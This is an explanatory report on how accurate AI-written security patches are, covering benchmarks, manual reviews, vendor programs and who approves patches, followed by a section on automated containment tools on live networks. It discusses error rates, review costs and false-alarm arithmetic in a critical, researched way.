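This problem long predates language models. GenProg, a research tool from 2009, randomly deleted, copied and swapped lines of a program and kept the versions that passed more tests. In 2015, Qi and colleagues reexamined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools. Most were incorrect, and many of GenProg's amounted to deleting functionality. If no test covers a feature, deleting it can stop a crash without failing any test. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that 92 to 98 percent of the patches in that study overfit the tests, depending on the tool.

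The same year, in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith and colleagues evaluated patches with held-out tests, which the repair tool had not seen. Patches that passed the tests the tool had seen could fail the held-out ones. Held-out tests have since become a standard way to measure overfitting, although a clinic or a software company usually has no spare tests to hold out.

Language models encode far more information about sensible code than GenProg does, so they rarely produce nonsense. Their wrong patches tend to look like the `min(free, 20)` example, which is tidy and would not alarm a hurried reviewer.

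### What manual reviewers found

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the AI Cyber Challenge's 63 planted flaws. MultiRetrieval specializes in security patches. Two reviewers independently examined by hand each patch that passed the automatic checks. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (37.7 percent) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6 percent) to be wrong.

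Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so these error rates are not current, but later models make the same kinds of error.

- Wrong root cause: PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files, could loop forever on some files. Agents put a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty loop in place.
- Incomplete fix: Another PDFBox flaw was in how the library read XML, a common data format. A patch tightened the settings but left out a critical one.
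- Altered function: In libavif, an image library, a patch produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures, because the color conversion also uses neighboring pixels.
- New bug: In the network tool shadowsocks, a patch added a stray `break` command that made part of the encoding code unreachable.
- Missing domain knowledge: In Wireshark, patches confused the length that a packet reports for itself with the length that the program has verified. An attacker can write any number into the first.

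These errors affect different terms of the earlier rule for installing a patch without review, *aL* > *pC*. A patch that misses the cause or only partly fixes it lowers *a*, the chance that the patch stops an attack during the wait. A patch that alters a function or adds a bug raises *p*, the chance of breaking something that review would have caught.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, call a patch that stops the known exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all," because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong during an attack, when blocking the exploit may be worth a broken feature for a day. But the organization should record the change as a mitigation and keep looking for a fix. Otherwise its inventory will list the flaw as closed, while attackers who compare the code before and after the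 patch, as exploit_agent did, learn where to look for what remains of the flaw.

### How accurate the contest's teams were

The seven competing systems also varied widely in the accuracy of the patches they submitted.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
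| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |

Shellphish's perfect score is based on 11 patches. A system that was right only 76 percent of the time would get 11 in a row right about once in 20 tries. Zhang and colleagues credit the score partly to Shellphish's strict filtering of its patches and partly to which flaws it happened to patch, and they don't conclude that the system had solved the problem.

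The bottom of the table is also hard to interpret. Theori and Fuzzing Brain lost most of their accuracy in bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Under the contest's rules, an extra patch counted as inaccurate even if it worked, and a patch that failed only the functional tests didn't count. The organizers also relied on automatic tests, so a patch with a subtle error could count as accurate. The table therefore can't show whether these systems made fewer mistakes than the two agents in the manual review.

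### Newer models

Members of Team Atlanta repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the same 63 flaws and ten combinations of newer models and coding tools, and reviewed all 630 results by hand. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combinations correctly patched about 45 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20 percent were wrong for the best combinations and about 40 percent for the worst, compared with about 38 percent in the earlier experiment. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them may be luck.

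The reviewers sorted 145 wrong patches by type, sometimes putting one patch in two groups. The largest group was the 55 patches that changed or broke normal behavior. For example, several agents added a correct check but also made the function stop early and skip the rest of its work. The reviewers also counted 38 patches that treated a symptom and 28 that added a check that was too weak.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on harder flaws. In its 213 tasks, the cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so that an agent could not simply patch the place where the program crashed. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely matched the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models remembered them. So the researchers also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code.

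| System | Stops the known crash | Also stops related crashes | Keeps normal behavior | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, the 2025 contest winner, with newer models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |

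OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, and its two rows differ only in the model. The newer model was only slightly better at stopping the known crash, which the older one already did almost every time. But among patches that stopped the crash, the share that failed the other checks fell from 56 percent to 41 percent, a real improvement that the first column doesn't show.

When Shen and colleagues raised the computing budget for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from $5 to $25 per task, its success rate rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. On 67 of the 213 tasks, all 11 systems they tested failed.

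Typical flaws are probably easier than these, since the researchers excluded cases in which the crash report leads straight to the cause. Le and colleagues used 112 historical bugs without that restriction and found a similar pattern. Over three generations of Claude models, the share of patches that stopped the known exploit rose from 77.7 to 90.2 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7's patches passed the developers' own tests for the fix in only 60.7 percent of cases. These tests can be too strict, because they sometimes require a detail of the official fix, such as the wording of an error message, that a good alternative patch wouldn't share.

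Newer models have come out since these experiments, so today's best rates may be better. Still, an operator in 2026 would have been unwise to assume that a patch was correct just because it passed the usual tests.

### What better checks catch

A patch may block one malicious input and let a slightly different one through. Testing it against many such inputs, called proofs of vulnerability, exposes this. In *PatchBench*, extra crashing inputs cut Codex's pass rate from 97.2 to 81.7 percent. The researchers made most of them by following the path of the original exploit and varying it, which yielded a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing. But extra inputs can't expose a patch that stops every attack by switching off a feature. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, produced such a patch for the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code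 that extracted details of encrypted connections.

**Fuzzing the patched program** can find crashes that nobody had a proof for, including some that the patch introduced. Shellphish fuzzed each patch for five minutes during the contest. A fuzzer usually needs a crash or a similar alarm to recognize a problem, so it would never find the overbooking in the clinic example. It also explores only some of a program's possible paths, so five minutes without an alarm is weak evidence about a large program.

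**Comparing old and new behavior.** A tool can run harmless inputs through the program before and after the patch and compare the results. This catches patches that change what the program does, which the first two checks mostly miss. Shen and colleagues found 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and confirmed by hand that all 18 were wrong.

They compared each patched program with one that already had a correct fix, which defenders don't have. A clinic could compare the patched program only with the vulnerable one, and a patch is meant to create some differences between the two. In the booking example, a correct patch changes what happens after a false cancellation, and the comparison would flag that change too.

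Automatically generated tests have the same weakness if the tool takes its expected answers from the old program. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found that adding such tests changed the patches for a set of 224 bugs but didn't make the wrong ones correct. A follow-up, *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), distinguished between fixing a bug incompletely and breaking behavior that had worked, and found that generated tests helped with the broken behavior.

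Even all these checks together miss some errors. Manual reviewers found that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed every check in *PatchBench* still left the cause partly unfixed.

A second model can read a patch and object to it without needing a crash. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. At low effort it accepted 67 percent. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9 percent of the correct patches.

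Suppose 20 of 100 passing patches are wrong, as in Team Atlanta's best results. A reviewer with these error rates would accept 9 of the wrong patches and about 73 of the right ones, so 11 percent of the accepted patches would be wrong. That is a good return on a review that cost roughly 15 cents. But the error rates were measured on ordinary bug fixes and may differ for security patches. For 32 of the study's 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have described what the failing test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the researchers are from Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses an AI reviewer to approve or block changes, although their results don't make a strong case for such tools.

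A model can also choose among several patches for the same flaw. Team Atlanta found that a model picking from three candidates did at least as well as the best single agent. A wrong patch may be easier to recognize beside a simpler, correct one. Choosing doesn't help when every candidate is wrong. In Yu and colleagues' tests with models from 2025, which allowed up to 30 attempts per flaw, every patch that passed the basic tests was wrong for 28 percent of the 209 flaws.

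A formal mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do, but it proves only the properties someone has written down. A proof that the booking page never looks past the 20th slot would succeed for both the wrong patch and the right one. To reject the wrong patch, someone would have to specify that `free` must always equal 20 minus the number of bookings. Such properties are easy to specify for a dozen lines of code but much harder for a program that many people have changed over 20 years.

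Related methods also struggle with large programs. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would make the program follow each path. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) tried a repair tool based on symbolic execution on 24 difficult flaws, and the underlying engine failed to run on any of them.

Geer's essay said that the AI Cyber Challenge's patches came with mathematical proofs, but Zhang and colleagues do not list formal proof among the seven systems' checks.

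### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Expert reviewers can see differences that automatic checks miss. Wang and colleagues compared their own repair tool, Kumushi, with Codex. The two were statistically indistinguishable when the researchers replayed exploits, ran the tests and tried variations found by fuzzing. Experts then compared the patches for 144 flaws without knowing which tool wrote each one. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and called the other 37 ties. A gap that large would be unlikely if the tools were equal.

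Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks checking the patches from their two agents, or about 44 minutes for each of the 110 results, assuming a 40-hour week. Generating the patches cost about $341 in model use. The reviewers also knew that many passing patches would be wrong and had the job of finding them, which gave them a great advantage over a busy maintainer.

None of these studies shows how many wrong patches an ordinary maintainer would approve. Measuring that would require giving maintainers a mix of right and wrong security patches, as Shen, Zhang and Wang did with models. The nearest figure comes from fixes that projects had already made. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 12 percent of security patches were defective. About 7 percent of all the patches didn't fully fix the flaw, and 5 percent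 introduced new ones.

Those errors got past whatever review the projects had, which shows that human-written patches are an imperfect standard. Shen and colleagues had to discard some of the developers' fixes they had planned to use as correct answers, because those fixes didn't remove the cause. The 12 percent doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody counted the bad patches they stopped. It also isn't directly comparable with the 20 percent for AI patches, which includes altered functions and describes patches before review.

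Experts also disagree about what counts as a wrong patch. When Shen, Zhang and Wang rechecked their 90 Django patches against written rules, they changed the verdict on 11. An organization would have to settle such cases before measuring its reviewers against a list of known bad patches.

A person may contribute more by explaining the flaw before the AI writes the patch than by reviewing the patch afterward. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that, in the study by Mierczuk and colleagues, correct guidance raised the AI's success rate to 65 percent, while incorrect guidance lowered it to 15.2 percent. For the booking page, a person could usefully tell the AI in one sentence that canceling a nonexistent booking must not free a slot. They would have to understand the flaw, but wouldn't have to work out from finished code whether the AI had identified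 it correctly.

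## AI patching in use and who still approves it

By the end of 2026, AI systems were writing patches for some of the most widely used software, but in nearly every documented case a person still decided whether to accept the code. Software acts automatically much more often at the last step, when a browser or phone installs an update that people have already approved elsewhere.

### The contest teams' later work

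By March 2026, finalists from the AI Cyber Challenge had used their systems to find 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. They had earned $830,000 of the extra $1.4 million in prizes, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The article doesn't report how many of the finalists' patches maintainers accepted.

The closest figures come from *Hack to the Future* by Woeste, who works for the nonprofit that helped report the contest's real flaws to maintainers. The FuzzingBrain team went on to find 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and 36 of them now have a fix in the project's own code. Team Atlanta found 25, of which nine have a fix and eight more have one in progress. In total, 45 of the 87 vulnerabilities have been fixed, or about half. Maintainers may have written some of those fixes themselves, so the share of machine-written patches they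 accepted could be lower.

People also checked the contest's findings before maintainers saw them. Engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidate flaws from the final, and some still turned out not to matter. The maintainers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when processing a file, so they don't count such an error as a vulnerability. A cyber reasoning system that only looks for crashes would patch it anyway.

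In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven of these systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams more than six months after the contest, because each depended on a cloud setup that the organizers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. The researchers adapted it to run without that setup, and it found ten new bugs in eight projects.

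Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to try the technology. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which finished third in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some were interested but couldn't get permission even to look for flaws, which doesn't change anything on a working system.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

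*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes Google's AI agent for repairing vulnerabilities. The agent writes a change, tests it and compares the program's old and new behavior. Google's researchers review every patch that passes these checks before sending it to the project, and the project's maintainers can still refuse it. This process is less autonomous than the paper's phrase "automatically creating and applying" patches suggests.

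As of October 2025, 72 of CodeMender's fixes had gone into open-source projects over about six months. Popa and Flynn don't say how many fixes Google submitted or how many the projects later reverted, so the figure is not an acceptance rate. CodeMender also rewrites code that has no known flaw, for example by adding safety checks to the image library libwebp. Reviewers are more important for these changes because there is no proof of vulnerability to test them against.

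OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a program to find and patch flaws in open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers use the company's models for both tasks but check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. The maintainers decide which patches to use.

Trail of Bits keeps a running count, which at one point showed 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had merged 472 of those patches, about 70 percent, and the other 207 were still open, so the count showed no refused patches. Maintainers may not have refused any, but it seems likelier that the count omits refused patches. The total of reported issues does include reports that Trail of Bits or the maintainers closed while sorting them. The count has no category for patches that projects merged and later reverted.

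An "issue" can also be minor. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on the code of one participating project, curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, and reported 22 issues. Soon afterward, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the largest set of figures. By November 2, its Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 candidates to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, or 12 percent. Anthropic sent about 63 percent of the reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

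Many of the reports outside the 12 percent may still be waiting for maintainers to address them, rather than rejected. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the program, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic also counts flaws that maintainers fixed in any way, so the figure doesn't measure how often they accepted Claude's patches.

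Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger nearly five months into the program. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 findings as fixed, but the ledger listed only 202 fixed findings and another 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Some of the gap may only reflect how rarely Anthropic updated the ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

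Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 percent. An organization that let the model decide which flaws were urgent enough to patch without approval would probably skip approval far too often.

Patching goes much faster when companies fix their own code. Anthropic's Claude Security tool scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, over three times as many as the open-source maintainers had fixed by November. Anthropic says this is because a company can change its own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate disclosure. Anthropic's figures don't show how carefully customers reviewed the patches or how many they later removed.

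### When findings outrun reviewers

In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes curl's figures from May, when security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. In the quoted post, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost every day checking reports, writing patches and advisories, and corresponding with researchers.

These reports were mostly good. In 2025, curl had suffered from AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and it stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the false ones had largely gone by April. But a credible report takes longer to assess than an obviously false one.

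The project then closed its reporting form for all of July. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) told anyone who found a flaw that month to wait until August to report it. Afterward, in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the result "fine" and the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers needed the rest, but attackers could still exploit any flaws they found during the pause.

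Machine-written patches would relieve only part of this load. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, Stenberg (2026) says that AI-assisted reports rarely contain fixes and take hours to days each to assess, but that the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. For curl, then, a correct AI-written patch with every report would save the smaller part of the work. Other projects value patches more. Chin and colleagues mention that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video tool, criticized Google for reporting valid bugs without patches.

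Stenberg's slides also quote an example from the vendor Contrast Security that shows how costs have shifted from finding possible flaws to reviewing them. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, not including any fixes.

One remedy is to filter findings before they reach the maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This spares the maintainers but moves the checking to somebody else, and Anthropic says human review is the limit on how fast it can report flaws.

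Open-source projects are still working out their rules. In a Linux Foundation survey reported by Zorz, 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that about a quarter of the code changes sent to them were low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was nearly a third, and maintainers there worried most about burnout. The survey grouped poor human work with good AI work, so it can't show how many AI-generated changes were bad.

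About a third of the projects had a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth banned them. Existing rules mostly require contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for checking the result. The Linux kernel's policy, for example, calls for an "Assisted-by:" line that names the tool and model. Disclosure depends on contributors' honesty, and about one in five said they never mention AI.

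Three in four maintainers also use AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic. About a quarter have no particular check for AI-assisted code. A maintainer who merges AI-written code after reading only an AI summary has still approved it, but is relying on a model to describe the code accurately.

### Hospital equipment

UPGRADE, ARPA-H's program for hospitals, has the most ambitious plans for installing patches. The agency launched it in 2024 with more than $50 million, aiming to build a system that would detect a threat and then automatically deploy a patch with as little interruption as possible, according to MeriTalk's *ARPA-H Investing $50M in Autonomous Cyber Defense for Hospitals*. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* attributes hospitals' slow patching to their large number of connected devices, limited technical resources and little tolerance for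 downtime.

*UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists the ten teams to which ARPA-H has since committed up to $43 million. Trail of Bits plans to generate and test several fixes for each flaw in a medical device. Aarno Labs plans to supply automatically written fixes with formal proofs. Northeastern University is building *digital twins*, simulated copies of a hospital's devices, so staff can see what a patch would disrupt before they install it on an infusion pump in use.

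Northeastern's twins are meant to help technical staff, administrators and clinicians "make informed decisions," which implies that people will still make the decisions. ARPA-H's director now speaks of securing equipment in days instead of months, which still leaves plenty of time for approval. ARPA-H describes what the teams intend to build but has not yet reported any patches on working hospital equipment.

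### Merging and installing without asking

Programmers have dropped approval for one common kind of code change, updates to *dependencies*. These are components that other people write and maintain, and most software relies on them. Tools such as Renovate check for new versions and propose each update to the project, which can set them to merge the update automatically if its tests pass. Many projects allow this only for small updates. Projects that merge updates this way assume that somebody reviewed the new version in the project that maintains the dependency.

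Phones and personal computers, like browsers, commonly install security updates without asking about each one. The owner has agreed to automatic updates in general, and can often postpone a restart or change the settings.

| Arrangement | Who approves the code | Who releases it | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest teams' tools | The project's maintainers | The project | Each operator, or an automatic updater |
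| CodeMender, on open-source projects | Google's researchers, then maintainers | The project | Each operator, or an automatic updater |
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits engineers, then maintainers | The project | Each operator, or an automatic updater |
| Claude Security | The customer's own team | The customer | The customer |
| UPGRADE | Still in development | Still in development | Automatic installation is the aim |
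| Automatic merging of dependencies | The component's maintainers, then only tests | The project that uses the component | Each operator, or an automatic updater |
| Browser and phone updates | The maker's staff | The maker | The device |

When these arrangements combine, very few people may read a patch. Suppose an AI system repairs an image library that the clinic's booking software uses, and a volunteer maintainer merges the patch on Monday. That night, the booking company's update tool merges the new version because its tests pass. If the company also releases automatically and the clinic's server updates itself, the patch could be running there by Tuesday morning. The company and the clinic would both be relying on one approval, from a volunteer who may have had 30 other reports to read that day.

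Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARPA-H do not report any system that writes a new patch and installs it in production with no person involved, and there is no good evidence that another vendor sells one. The machines in DARPA's 2016 contest did both, but only inside the contest. Mondoo's software can reapply a fix without further approval once an engineer has approved it. A company could already be running a fully automatic system inside its own cloud service, where it needs nobody else's permission, and its customers might not find out unless a patch failed.

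## Automated containment on live networks

Software rarely installs a new patch on a working system unless somebody has approved the code, but it cuts off accounts and machines without approval every day. Microsoft (2026) reports that attack disruption, its automatic containment feature, contains more than 81,000 user accounts a month. If the software is wrong, the employees who use those accounts can't work.

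### From alert to isolation in 128 seconds

A single sign of attack is usually ambiguous. An employee may have a good reason to click a link in an email, sign in from a new internet address or connect to an unfamiliar server. Slides published by Infinigate (2024) show how Microsoft's software links such events. In their example, an employee clicks a link, the employee's computer connects to an internet address, and someone then signs in to the employee's account from that address. Together, these events suggest that the link led to a fake login page whose operator is now using the account.

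The software combines such signals into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and acts only if its confidence is high enough. Microsoft defines confidence as a detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct, and says it keeps this at 99 percent or higher for containment. The figure describes a detector's record over many cases, not the probability that a given laptop is compromised. Microsoft runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

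In Microsoft's account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, an employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. At 9:23:20, two detection engines raised alerts, one for suspicious commands and one for a pattern typical of attacks. The security software took 102 seconds to combine the alerts, check for signs of spread and choose isolation. It started the isolation 14 seconds later and finished it in another 12.

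The 128 seconds start at the first detection. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 8:30 and 9:22, so the attacker may have had most of an hour on the computer before that detection. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity after the isolation, but nobody can know whether waiting ten more minutes for an analyst to approve it would have been too late.

### Exemptions, expiry and release

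Microsoft's software can also cut off a machine that doesn't run it. In device containment, computers enrolled in the service block traffic to and from the suspect machine, as trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* explains. Isolation, the action used at QNET, makes the suspect machine block its own traffic. Isolation is a preview feature and works only on enrolled workstations.

The software can also contain a user. According to Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, enrolled machines then block the kinds of incoming traffic attackers commonly use, including network logins, file sharing and remote desktop sessions, while allowing legitimate traffic.

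Attack disruption is built in, and a customer who wants to turn it off completely has to open a support case. Administrators can themselves exempt particular accounts, device groups or IP addresses, although Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. An organization would most want to exempt its most important servers, which are also the machines an intruder would most want to control.

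Isolation expires automatically after a limited time. A wrongly isolated laptop reconnects even if nobody notices the mistake, but so does a compromised laptop that nobody has investigated. Staff can release a machine or account sooner from the security console, where Microsoft warns that releasing it too early could let the attacker resume. Microsoft also cautions that a company's own script could restore a stolen account during an attack if it regularly re-enables every current employee's account.

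### Software that learns what is normal

Darktrace's software learns how each device and user on a network usually behaves and looks for departures from that pattern. In a ransomware case described in Darktrace's *Threat Discovery*, it responded one second after detecting the encryption and blocked the infected machine's unusual connections for five minutes. The attacker had encrypted four files by then.

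This approach can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, because the software doesn't need to recognize the method. But plenty of harmless activity is also unusual, such as the first run of a new backup program. Darktrace limits the harm from such mistakes by blocking only the unusual connections, and only briefly. Under the threshold rule, a smaller *C* lets the software act on a lower *q*. This works less well in an emergency. If a hospital's main server fails and staff switch to a spare, the software might block the connections they need because those connections are unusual.

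Darktrace's customers can restrict its software to certain hours, devices or events, or start in a mode where staff must approve each action. Darktrace says many customers switch to full autonomy within weeks. That suggests they can tolerate the software's mistakes, but doesn't show how often it makes them.

### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Suppose a network sees a million harmless events and ten attacks a day, and a detector catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless events. If software acted on every alarm, it would act correctly about 10 times a day and wrongly about 100 times, so about 9 percent of its actions would be correct.

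In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *A* the number of attacks, *f* the false-positive rate and *H* the number of harmless events,

precision = *dA* / (*dA* + *fH*)

Precision here is 9.9 / (9.9 + 100), or 9 percent. Catching every attack would barely raise it, because harmless events outnumber attacks so heavily. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001 percent would raise precision to about 50 percent.

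Nine percent is above the 2 percent threshold for isolating an office laptop in the earlier example, but far below the 50 percent threshold for the hospital's records server during the day. Even if only laptops were affected, a company with 100 wrongful isolations a day would probably turn the software off.

If the software acts only when two detectors, each as good as the first, flag the same event, the result depends on how often they make the same mistake.

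| Rule for acting | Correct actions a day | Wrongful actions a day | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Two detectors with unrelated errors | 9.8 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats 1 in 1,000 of the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats 1 in 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |

If two detectors make unrelated errors, requiring both to flag an event before the system acts prevents nearly all wrongful actions and misses hardly any more attacks. But two detectors often respond to the same harmless cause. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes a test network in which an administrator's routine health check looks exactly like an intruder's scan, and a backup job logs in to the same server as the intruder. A detector for scans and a detector for unusual logins could both flag an administrator who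 runs both jobs in one morning.

A software fault can also make detectors fail together. In 2022 a code error at Microsoft caused a large number of false ransomware alerts, many of them about ordinary Office files, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers*. These were alerts, not containment actions, but correlating alerts from different detectors would offer little protection if one bad update affected several of them.

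### Vendors' results and a mass lockout

If exactly 99 percent of Microsoft's account containments were correct, about 800 a month would be wrong. This is an estimate from two of the company's figures, not a count of errors. Across all of Microsoft's customers, 800 mistakes may be acceptable given the attacks that the correct containments stop.

High precision also doesn't show how many attacks the software misses, since a detector that acts only in the most obvious cases can be very precise. Microsoft judges whether an action was correct partly from machine-learning results and correlated signals, along with expert review. If all of these wrongly indicated that a harmless machine was compromised, Microsoft could count the action against it as correct.

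Vendors' case studies show what containment can prevent. Microsoft says its software stopped one email fraud within four minutes of the first activity, before the attacker could divert any payroll. In a ransomware case Microsoft describes, about half an hour after activity began, attackers used a stolen account and a computer that wasn't enrolled to try to encrypt other machines over the network. The software had already contained the account, so the enrolled machines were safe. It also contained the other accounts the attackers tried later that day. Vendors tend to publish their successes, so these cases don't show how often containment comes too late.

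In April 2025, many users were wrongly locked out by Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, not by attack disruption. Microsoft had discovered that it was mistakenly storing some customers' sign-in tokens. When it canceled the tokens to protect those customers, it accidentally generated alerts that their passwords might have leaked. Administrators at various organizations then reported mass lockouts, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

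*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a lockout first-hand. The writer couldn't sign in on a Saturday morning, found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service status page, and got back in by resetting the password. That fix is quick for one person who knows where to look, but would be much harder for a help desk with hundreds of locked-out employees, especially if its own staff were among them.

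### Defenders trained on simulated networks

Many researchers want to replace fixed rules with *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score well. The software may need millions of attempts, and no company would let it practice by disconnecting real servers, so researchers usually train it on a simulated network.

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that entrants submit software that must remove attackers and keep services available to users. The fourth challenge uses a team of defending agents on a simulated company network. The score falls when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action.

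Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, retested the two defenders that other researchers usually use as baselines. One of them, KEEP, often restored machines from a clean copy, but only 45.6 percent of those restorations were justified by its own criterion. Both defenders lost about six times as many points when the simulated attacker was changed to concentrate on doing damage.

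The scores are also less informative than they look. A one-point penalty for every restoration, which the challenge's published reward tables omit, accounted for 41 percent of the points KEEP lost. Identical copies of a defender scored up to 14.9 points apart by chance, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use that learned its responses this way.

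Simulators also leave out login delays, actions that only partly succeed, and services that depend on one another. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early experiment with CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, in which defenders trained in simulation succeeded only 66 percent of the time on a matching network of virtual machines. They spent three days training their own defender directly on eight virtual machines running real software. It lost about half as many points as two standard methods, but it faced only two scripted attackers.

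### Doing nothing against doing too much

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break in while simulated employees exchanged email and opened files. The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network, but they could not undo either action. The damage from a mistake therefore kept growing until the two hours were up.

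The researchers ran 134 of these episodes with automated defenders and also tested five people experienced in reading security logs. The table shows average costs with simulated employees present (lower is better). The focused attacker headed for one payroll server, while the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Focused attacker: cost of attack | Focused attacker: cost of defense | Focused attacker: total | Exploring attacker: total |
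|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false and missing alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

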